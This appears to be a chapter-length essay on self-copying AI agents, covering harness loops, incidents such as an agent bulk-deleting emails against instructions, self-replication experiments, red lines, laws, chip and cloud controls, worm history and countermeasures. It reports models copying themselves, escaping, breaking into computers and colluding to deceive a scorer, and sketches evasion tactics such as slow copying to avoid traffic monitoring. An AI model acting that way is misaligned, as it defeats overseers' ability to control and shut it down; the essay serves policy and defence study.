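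Suppose a user asks a model to back up a photo folder. The model replies with a command that copies the folder to an external drive. The harness runs the command and gets an error because the drive is full. The next prompt includes the error message, so the model writes a command that lists the drive's contents. The list shows a large backup from 2019. The model then writes a command to delete the old backup, and after the harness runs it, the copy succeeds.

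Nobody told the model to delete anything. The initiative came from combining a text predictor with a stated goal and an error message. A careful programmer would have the harness ask the user before running any command that deletes files. That check can be a few lines of code, and anyone who runs the harness on their own computer can remove it.

The goal also lasts only because the harness keeps sending it, since the model itself retains nothing between prompts. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs some lasting record of its goal to pursue it, and a text file is enough. They acknowledge that this affects their own design, the Scientist AI, because a user could repeatedly ask it what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answer, and feed back the result.

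Their remedy is a guardrail. A second copy of the predictor would estimate the chance that an answer leads to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if that chance were too high. This could work well on a company's own servers, but a thief who had the weights could run the predictor without the guardrail. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees cover goals that arise inside the predictor but do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent.

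Narrower systems are harder to convert into autonomous agents. If asked what to do next, a model that only translates will translate the question. Drexler's separate services therefore offer some protection that a general question-answerer does not, as long as nobody has access to a service that makes plans.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

People began building such loops as soon as models were good enough to make them interesting. In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in one. Within weeks, somebody had named a copy ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but achieved nothing. Other users asked for market research or software, but their agents often repeated the same step until the users stopped them.

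AutoGPT could act autonomously but was unreliable. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time, it will complete all 20 without an error 90 percent of the time. Models have since improved greatly, so a harness much like AutoGPT's now produces a far more effective agent.

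By early 2026 many people were running OpenClaw on their own computers, with access to their email, calendars and messages. In February Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails in bulk although she had told it to ask before acting. She tried to stop it from her phone, failed, and had to run to the computer. She said the inbox was so large that the software had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. A requirement for approval written into the harness's code, rather than the prompt, would have survived the condensing.

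With modest skill and free software, anyone who has the weights of a capable general model can turn it into an agent. The company behind a closed model has some control, because it can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Once the weights are public or stolen, the maker's decision to build only a tool doesn't prevent others from making an agent. The new agent would get its task from whoever runs it and would be no more capable than the model inside it. But it could act without supervision, and a careless user could start it as easily as a malicious one.

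### Why copying is easier to leave out

Companies earn money from agents that work for hours without help, but almost no customer needs a product that spreads itself. A business that wants ten more agents starts them itself, and wants to know where they are running and what they cost. Some agents that manage online services start extra copies when demand rises, but they do so through software on the owner's machines, where the owner can cap the number.

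A maker could therefore deny its agents access to their own weights, train them not to install themselves elsewhere, and have the harness block any attempts, and it would lose hardly any sales. It would lose many more by removing the underlying skill, because that skill consists mostly of routine server work that customers pay for.

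## Rules against self-copying systems, and whom they bind

If AI makers deliberately left self-copying out of a product, they would be following biologists and engineers who have done the same with other replicators, sometimes before any law required it. Whether those earlier efforts succeeded depended on what the makers gave up by accepting the limit and on who could build the same thing without it.

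### Replicators with built-in limits

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, usually into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumor virus could escape and settle in people's intestines. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. For riskier work, researchers would use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory.

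The microbiologist Roy Curtiss built such a strain and named it χ1776, after the American bicentennial. It could not make two substances it needed to grow, and bile killed it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that allowed at most one cell in 100 million of such a strain to survive outside the laboratory. A small flask can hold 100 billion bacteria, so a spill might still leave a thousand survivors, and researchers also had to work behind physical barriers.

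The limit delayed research because the strain grew slowly and was awkward to handle. NIH relaxed the rules a few years later, when experiments suggested that the ordinary laboratory strain already survived poorly in people. The rules bound only laboratories that took federal research money. Companies could legally ignore them but generally complied, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city.

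Nanotechnologists found a limit on self-copying machines that might not make them less useful. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular machines that copy themselves and warned that they could overrun the living world. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needs free-living machines of this kind. A desktop factory can build a second factory, and the two can then build two more, while every part stays fixed in place and relies on outside instructions and specially prepared chemicals. Output grows exponentially, but a factory stops without supplies. Phoenix and Drexler expected this design to be simpler and more efficient than a machine that has to find its own materials.

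The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, had already published voluntary guidelines in 2000, under which artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Nobody has yet been able to build either kind of machine, so nobody has had a reason to break the guidelines.

Gene drives are a harder case. A gene normally passes to half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average, and carrying the drive cuts that by 20 percent. While carriers are rare, each leaves about 1.6 new carriers (an R of 1.6), so the drive spreads. Without the copying step, R would be 0.8 and the gene would die out.

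The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues designed a drive that fades out for this reason. They split it into a chain of parts in which each part copies the next, but nothing copies the part at the base. The base part becomes rarer over time, followed by each part that depends on it, until the whole drive stops. Users must release many more insects for this drive to work, whereas a few carriers of an ordinary drive might be enough to change a species across a continent. Anyone who can build the limited drive can also build the ordinary one, because it has fewer parts.

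Like a nanofactory's designers, AI makers would lose little by leaving out unprompted copying. But unlike with a nanofactory, anyone who downloads a capable model can restore this behavior with a prompt and a free harness.

### Red lines without legal force

The best-known rule on self-copying AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), drafted in Beijing, states that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This covers making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability. A separate red line states that no AI system should act to increase its power unduly.

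The red line on copying covers what a system is able to do, so a system can cross it without ever having copied itself unasked. Taken literally, it already prohibits Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself to three machines in Palisade's experiment after a single prompt. A person had approved the copying, but nobody helped with it.

The scientists wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the lines. That is difficult for a capability, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor harness.

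The statement has no legal force. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. The scientists proposed that governments register the largest models, and that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit finds their rules good enough. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, also proposes withholding market access as a penalty.

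The series has since turned to more immediate dangers. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the June 2026 statement is mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse by people with little technical skill. It treats loss of control over autonomous systems as one of the longer-term challenges.

A much larger group signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but does not name any. The French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, comes with answers to common questions that give examples, such as a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization" and a ban on systems that people cannot immediately terminate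 after losing control of them. The organizers add that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line.

This version drops the requirement of human assistance, which leaves it unclear whether one order at the start authorizes every later copy. If it does, somebody who deliberately releases a self-copying agent has authorized all of its copies.

The organizers' account of progress up to mid-2026 lists workshops in five countries, talks with diplomats from more than twenty, and supportive remarks by political leaders, but no agreement.

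### Binding law in Europe and California

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models names self-replication. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show compliance with the Act another way.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists the capability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" as a possible source of serious risk. Signatories must assess every covered model for loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. A model that can copy itself is therefore legal if its maker has assessed the risk and can defend the decision to accept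 it.

Some of the detailed provisions are more demanding. If a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, the company must report this within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was harmed. The definition of insider threats includes the model itself, along with disgruntled employees and spies. Companies must also keep a register of every device that holds the weights. But these storage rules protect only unreleased weights, so they don't apply to a model that anyone may download.

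*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It does not mention replication, but one of the risks it covers is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

California's reporting duty is narrower than Europe's. The theft or escape of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model copied itself to an outside server without causing either, that provision would not apply. The developer might still have to report the copying under another provision, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

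Both laws decide which models to cover by how much computing was used to train them. The European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. The heaviest duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European code's drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

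Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B is the smallest model known to have copied itself from machine to machine in a chain. It would fall below both thresholds if Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure for its earlier Qwen3 models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, which would put the total at about 6 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but only after somebody brings the danger to its attention.

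*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use such thresholds as a first filter, follow them with direct tests of a model's abilities, and adjust them as the technology changes. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models to pass Europe's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep the work manageable but could weaken controls on self-copying, because it would exempt more of the small models that can run on the most machines.

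California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### The American bills of 2026

In September 2026 two groups of American legislators proposed much stricter rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators were also seeking a ban.

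*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence, including any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

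*Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, place independent auditors inside leading laboratories, and set standards for kill switches and for isolating test systems from outside networks. The bill would also add controls to stop models from escaping onto the internet, which is the closest either proposal comes to a rule on self-copying.

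Khanna drew on talks with several nonprofits, including METR, Palisade and MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Cappelletti thinks the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The bills currently bind nobody, but they show what some legislators would accept.

### What the companies promised, and changed

OpenAI and Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues trace how both companies moved away from this.

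| Document | Status of autonomous replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first version (2023) | A capability that triggers the ASL-3 safeguards |
| Version 2.0 (2024) | A "checkpoint" that does not by itself require those safeguards |
| Version 3.0 (2026) | No longer among the ASL-3 thresholds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, early version (2023) | Part of a tracked category, which could hold up a release |
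| Version 2 (2025) | A research category, which cannot |

ASL-3 is a level of protection against misuse and theft of the weights. When Anthropic introduced the checkpoint, it said that a model reaching it would get further testing and that the company would speed up its work on stronger safeguards. OpenAI's second version limits tracking to capabilities whose harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It lists replication among the subjects that deserve study but do not yet meet those conditions.

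There is a reasonable case for these changes. Copying does little damage unless the copies can also do something harmful, and OpenAI still tracks hacking and AI self-improvement separately. The change at Anthropic also had less practical effect than it appears from the table, because the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 out of concern about biological weapons.

But copying makes every other harmful ability harder to stop, and a framework that judges each ability separately can miss this. Anthropic and OpenAI also removed the trigger during the same period when their models went from almost never completing Palisade's copying task to completing it often. The organizers of the Global Call cite both companies' frameworks as evidence that red lines on AI behavior already operate, but both frameworks have moved away from a red line on replication.

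A company can rewrite its voluntary commitments. SB 53 makes this a little harder by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. A developer may still remove a threshold if it gives a reason.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* of September 2026 covers how models behave rather than what they can do. Its models would have to accept being shut down, and to let a task fail if finishing it required getting around a rule. Training on long tasks tends to weaken this second habit. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft. It plans to use a revised version from 2027, but even a perfect code would bind only Microsoft's own models.

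### Builders who would ignore a rule

A defender of the proliferation argument can accept that all these rules are sensible but object that they restrain only people who obey them, while the argument is about people who don't. If careful companies slow down and reckless ones do not, the rules could even make a reckless company more likely to reach AGI first.

That objection fits outlaws better than careless builders, who usually run registered businesses with customers, bank accounts and employees who could go to prison. OpenAI and Anthropic are both such businesses, and their agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026. An outside auditor checking whether test machines could reach the internet might have found the configuration error at Anthropic. Premise 2 of the argument depends on mistakes like these, so rules can weaken that premise even if some people ignore them.

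How much a rule helps depends on whether it binds the builders who cause most of the risk. In the earlier example of nine careful builders and one careless one, the combined risk was 10.8 percent a year. Halving the risk from the nine careful builders lowers the total only to 10.4 percent, while halving the risk from the careless builder lowers it to 5.9 percent. A mild rule that binds the careless builder would do more good than a strict rule that binds only the careful ones.

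The record of arms control gives the objection some support. The Global Call's organizers cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, as proof that rivals can cooperate. But the Soviet Union had ratified it, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. The convention has no inspectors. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 metric tons, but international investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, after Syria had joined that convention and given up its declared stockpile.

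Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an organizer of the Global Call, thinks an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect AI companies, would help enormously. It probably would for companies that train large models, but inspectors would have no facility to visit when someone retrains a downloaded model at home.

### Chips

A government that cannot rely on builders to obey its rules can try to control something they need, most obviously chips. The table shows the estimated chip time for different tasks, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 to $4 an hour, the price that Air and colleagues' figures imply.

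| Task | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model at California's threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $170 to $280 million |
| Train a model at Europe's threshold | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $17 to $28 million |
| Train a model like Qwen3.6-27B | 6 × 10^24 | 4 million | $10 to $16 million |
| Retrain Qwen3.6-27B on 100 million tokens | 1.6 × 10^19 | 11 | $28 to $45 |

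Training a model like Qwen3.6-27B from scratch would take a thousand H100s more than five months. A government that tracked large chip purchases could find such a project. It would have to look well beyond the leading developers, because Epoch AI estimates that together they probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Controls on chips are useless against the case in the last row of the table, because retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals can cost less than a pair of shoes.

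The weakness matters less to the proliferation argument than it first appears, because that argument is about AGI, and a small model that can copy itself between poorly guarded machines is not AGI. As long as building AGI requires a large training run and developers keep the weights secret, chip controls apply where the danger is greatest. The controls would gradually weaken. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that costs $170 to $280 million to train today could be matched for about $2 to $3 million in a little over four years. A government could use that time to prepare, but the controls would not be a permanent solution.

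### Cloud companies

Most AI developers who need many chips rent them, so cloud companies can refuse to supply them. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. Even without understanding a customer's model, a provider can see that the customer has rented a thousand GPUs for months.

The same provider would learn little from a customer who rents one GPU for a day. Air and colleagues point out that people in the AI industry routinely move large model files and run GPU servers, so a self-copying agent's early steps look much like ordinary work. Identity checks would still help investigators trace a careless customer afterwards, if the customer had used a real name and had not bought the computer.

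### Publishing weights

Millions of people can download an open-weight model, but only a few companies can afford to train a good one and give it away. A rule for publishers would therefore cover far more potential misuse than a rule for users. It could require a company to test, before releasing a model's weights, whether the model can copy itself once its refusals are removed.

A publisher whose model failed such a test would have no easy remedy. Users can undo training that makes the model refuse, and removing the underlying skill would take away something customers want. The publisher could keep the weights private and sell access, but open weights are the main attraction of its product.

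The rule would also have to apply in China, where Alibaba publishes the Qwen models and Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete the full cycle in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. Z.ai signed the Global Call. Signing does not commit it to a ban on self-replication, because the call names no specific red line, but it suggests that the company might take part in talks about one.

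No rule of this kind can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Qwen3.6-27B is on an unknown number of private disks, and the owners of those disks can keep copying it whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides.

### Liability

Governments can also make builders pay for the harm they cause. The penalty has to be large compared with what a company saves by breaking the rule. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it. If skipping a safety test saves $20 million, a company that cares only about money will skip the test even if it is certain to be fined. The prison terms in the Sanders bill would be harder to treat as a business expense.

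Large damages do not deter a small company that could never pay them. Khanna's bill addresses this by requiring extensive liability insurance before a company releases a model. With its own money at stake, an insurer would have reason to inspect the company's safety measures and charge a careless builder more. But insurers have no past claims for escaped AI to base their prices on, as they do for fires and floods. They also cannot cover the disaster in premise 3, because it would leave no survivors to compensate.

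The law could still cover open-weight models by holding their publishers liable. A company earns little from each download of free weights, so if it had to insure against everything users might do with them, it would probably publish fewer of its strongest models. Much of the harm would fall on universities and small businesses that rely on free models.

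## Stopping a self-copying system after release

Rules, liability and insurance work before a release. The proliferation argument assumes that if they fail once, nothing done afterwards can help. This assumption holds only if defenders can't remove every copy and the remaining copies can still do serious harm. Defenders have often failed to remove every copy of an ordinary computer worm, but the remaining copies have done limited harm.

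### How four outbreaks ended

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread between Unix computers through software flaws and weak passwords. It reached perhaps 6,000 of the about 60,000 computers then on the internet, a figure based on a guess at MIT. Morris had set it to reinfect machines too often, so they slowed to a halt and everyone noticed. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm and sent out repairs within about two days. The worm was stored only in memory, so restarting a repaired computer removed it completely. Many sites had disconnected from the network for safety, which also cut them off from the repairs.

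Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft repaired the Windows flaw it used. Estimates of its peak size run from several million computers to about 15 million. Each infected machine checked 250 web addresses a day for new instructions, using the date to calculate the addresses. A coalition of companies and researchers calculated the same addresses and registered them first. Conficker's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which each machine tried 500, so a single address the coalition missed could pass instructions to about 1 percent of the machines every day. They also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. The coalition still blocked most of the addresses, and the creators eventually stopped releasing new versions. About a million machines were still infected six years later, although nobody was sending them instructions.

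WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded payment, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. It first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it quit if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for about $11 on the first day, which stopped most of the spread. Altered versions without this off switch kept circulating, and one halted production at the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

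The operators of Kimwolf, the botnet of more than two million devices, directed its spread, so it was not strictly a worm. They reached television boxes behind home routers by using services that route strangers' traffic through home internet connections. In late 2025 a large service of this kind closed that path, and network companies blocked hundreds of the servers that sent Kimwolf commands. The operators moved their control addresses to the Ethereum blockchain, where no registrar can delete them. According to the security firm Synthient, the botnet grew back from almost nothing to two million devices within days after one takedown.

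Defenders did best against the two programs whose authors did not respond. Conficker and Kimwolf lasted longer because people kept changing them. Conficker became mostly a nuisance once its authors stopped. An AI replicator could make such changes itself, so its leftover copies might not stay harmless.

### Why a repair may not be enough

Repairing a flaw stops a fixed program, but an agent that looks for new flaws can keep spreading as long as at least one usable flaw is open. If agents find λ new flaws a month, and each stays usable for W months before most owners install the repair, then

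average number of usable flaws = λ × W

If one new flaw is discovered each month and each takes two months to repair, two are usable at any time on average. If the discoveries come at random, no flaw is usable 13.5 percent of the time (e^(−2)). If owners install repairs within six days instead, the average falls to 0.2, and no flaw is usable 82 percent of the time.

Two months is not a pessimistic figure, since the WannaCry outbreak came about two months after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw it exploited. For a cheap television box whose maker never issues updates, W has no limit.

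Patching a flaw does not remove copies already installed. The Conficker worm even patched the flaw it had used to get in, to keep other malware out. A copy of an AI agent could wait on an infected machine until it or another copy found a new flaw, so defenders have to find and remove copies as well as repair software.

Defenders have one advantage here, because the makers of a program can search it for flaws before releasing it, using the same AI that attackers use. If the program has a limited number of flaws that current AI can find, the makers may find most of them first, which would lower λ. This helps only where somebody still maintains the software.

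### Catching copies on the move

AI models are so large that defenders have a chance to notice them spreading, which they did not have with a worm as small as SQL Slammer. Live Science quotes an expert who expects moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a similar view from offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even moderate monitoring would make the results far less alarming. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is more worried and expects that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

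O'Reilly's point is strongest for large companies, which own many of the best chips and can afford to monitor them. Households own many slow, badly secured devices and rarely monitor them. A replicator would do best on powerful computers that nobody monitors closely, such as those in a small business or a university laboratory. Neither side has counted these computers.

Home networks are partly monitored, because their traffic passes through an internet provider. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that the Anthropic team sees large file transfers between devices that don't normally communicate as a useful warning sign, and suggests that providers could quarantine infected customers.

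An agent could weaken that signal by copying itself slowly. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film. A television box that sent out that much data in an hour would stand out, but sending it over ten days would take only about 5 kilobytes a second. The spread would then be much slower. Even if every copy made another every ten days and nobody removed any, 20 doublings would take more than six months. Copies could also download the model from a public website, which would look like ordinary traffic from the customer's side, but the website's operators might notice thousands of television boxes requesting the same file.

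Quarantine has worked against simpler malware. In 2019, Orçun Çetin and colleagues tested it with customers of a Dutch internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai, a botnet program that targets cameras and routers. When the provider restricted a customer's connection and explained how to clean the device, 92 percent of the infections were gone within two weeks. An email alone made no measurable difference. However, unlike Mirai, which disappears when a device restarts, a model saved to disk would remain.

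Quarantine by only some providers would work less well against an agent that notices which ones take part. Suppose R is 1.5, and the participating providers serve half of the vulnerable devices and immediately cut off every copy. A program that picks targets at random would waste half its attempts, so R would fall to 0.75 and the copies would die out. An agent that learned to avoid those providers would spend its attempts on the other half of the devices, and R would stay near 1.5 until those devices ran short.

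Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) adds measures such as watching for models that run for long periods on consumer devices and setting up honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract intruders so that defenders can study them. A honeypot might reveal more about an AI agent than about an ordinary worm, because it could capture the agent's prompt and notes in readable text. In 2024 Dario Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that hides instructions in its replies to derail an attacking language model. It worked in more than 95 percent of their trials, though newer models may be harder to fool.

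These measures work best in combination, because the chance of a new copy is the product of the chances at each stage. If one measure halves the chance of finding a device, another halves the chance of getting in, and a third halves the chance of installing a working copy, R falls to an eighth of its value, even though each measure fails half the time.

Anthropic does not expect such measures to remove every copy. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect and also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay". For a weak replicator, that world might look much like the present one, in which criminal botnets are a permanent problem on the internet. In Arntz's *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois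 considers people using AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat currently than AI systems going rogue.

### Off switches

A company can switch off a model on its own servers, and AI companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms to do this, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Nobody knows yet whether these mechanisms would stop a system designed to evade them, and they would not reach copies running elsewhere.

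The time between an escape and its discovery matters a great deal. Rep. Lieu's office writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days in July 2026. In four days, a replicator that doubles every two days would grow from one copy to four. At the pace of Palisade's chain, four days would allow more than 100 rounds of copying, though the supply of vulnerable machines would run out long before that.

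### Last resorts

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider measures that would be too extreme to use against an ordinary computer worm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes a severe case in which the AI can keep running without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe.

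| Option | Intended effect | Main obstacle | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the AI runs on | Buildings shield computers, and covering the world would take hundreds of warheads | Ruined power grids, and possibly nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can't spread or coordinate | The internet has many independent routes, most of them outside American control | Damage to finance, public safety and other services, for as long as it lasts |
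| AI built to fight the rogue AI | Other programs starve its copies of computing power or delete them | Nobody has built such a system | People might lose control of the new AI too |

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse of up to 50,000 volts per meter on the ground, which can put 500 volts across a wire one centimeter long. That could destroy small electronic components, but a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, and large data centers may have similar protection. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that the same coverage of a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses while the atmosphere recovers. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for a first strike. An AI with shielded machines or backups might also recover sooner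 than the people who set off the explosions, because they would have destroyed their own power grid.

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. The first is to withdraw the announcements that networks send each other about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers did this at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of those carriers are probably outside the United States. The second is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this might be more feasible. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. But people need names more than an AI does, since a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The third is to physically disable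 the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some bundles of undersea cable. This would disrupt most traffic, though the rest could take other routes.

Any internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to organize the cleanup without the internet. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm outbreak of 1988 faced the same problem on a tiny scale.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are the most promising of his options, though highly speculative. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto infected machines and use up their computing power on pointless work. Another would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. In August 2003, somebody released a similar program, a worm called Welchia that entered Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia was programmed to remove itself later, but its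 search for new machines produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

A hunter AI strong enough to defeat an adaptable AI might need so much independence that people could not control it. It could, however, run on whole data centers while its opponent had only stolen machines. Vermeer concludes that none of the tools is reliable, so preventing such a crisis is essential. His conclusion covers only the worst case, since he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center. An AI found while it is still in a few known places is much easier to stop.

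Governments would also have to agree on what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to find out who was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. An AI that could make its attacks look like the work of a hostile state might gain a lot of time.

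### Whether good AIs would stop a bad one

If aligned AIs are common, they might do this work continuously, not just in an emergency. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that they would often fail even if powerful, because attack is easier than defense in many areas and people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act without approval. Defenders also have limited resources, and Byrnes expects them to respect laws and social norms that an out-of-control AGI can ignore.

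The law makes it harder for a defensive AI to delete copies of a rogue one. Suppose a company's AI finds copies of a rogue AI on 10,000 home computers and knows how to delete them. Entering those computers without permission is a crime in most countries, even to help the owner. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the people who control a defensive AI would be liable for what it does, so it could not operate outside the law, and that if it did, the public backlash would grow with its power. Governments can change this law. In 2021 a U.S. court allowed the FBI to enter hacked email servers and remove intruders' software without telling the owners first. But that permission took weeks to arrive, and such permission covers only one country at a time.

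Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the best-known reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99 percent, split into 99 groups that each have as much as the unaligned AI. If each group can copy whatever strategy the unaligned AI uses to gain influence, each should do as well as it does, and people should keep about 99 percent of the influence. The argument depends on the assumption that such copying is always possible. Christiano lists several ways this could fail, for example if aligned AI is less capable than unaligned AI.

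*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* criticizes this outlook as "just a numbers game". It objects that the argument assumes AIs that start out perfectly aligned and never have to worry that the systems they build will go rogue. The argument is also weaker if most defensive AIs are copies of a few models, because a hidden flaw in one model could turn a large part of the 99 percent into allies of the attacker. The OpenAI agents that worked together to deceive a scorer were mostly copies of one model.

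Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied in 2025 to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI infects nearly everyone with a pathogen that causes no symptoms until the AI triggers it. Buterin objects that the AI's abilities improve enormously while everyone else's defenses hardly change. He argues that a world with such advanced biology could also have filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air, tests that detect new pathogens early, and better treatments. He expects AI to remove so many software flaws that computer security will eventually favor defenders. He also expects people to have their own AI assistants that warn them of manipulation. He concludes that defensive technology should be in as many hands as possible.

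If defenses of this kind worked, they would protect people from deliberate misuse as well as accidents. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that stopping a superintelligence when it tries to do harm would also protect people from one that faithfully serves a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power.

### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about which side has a head start. Christiano's argument requires an aligned AGI that can copy the escaped system's strategy, so it does not apply if the first AGI is the one that escapes. The argument is much stronger if aligned AGIs have already spent years repairing software. Buterin's defenses also need a head start, because people have to install the air filters before the pathogen arrives.

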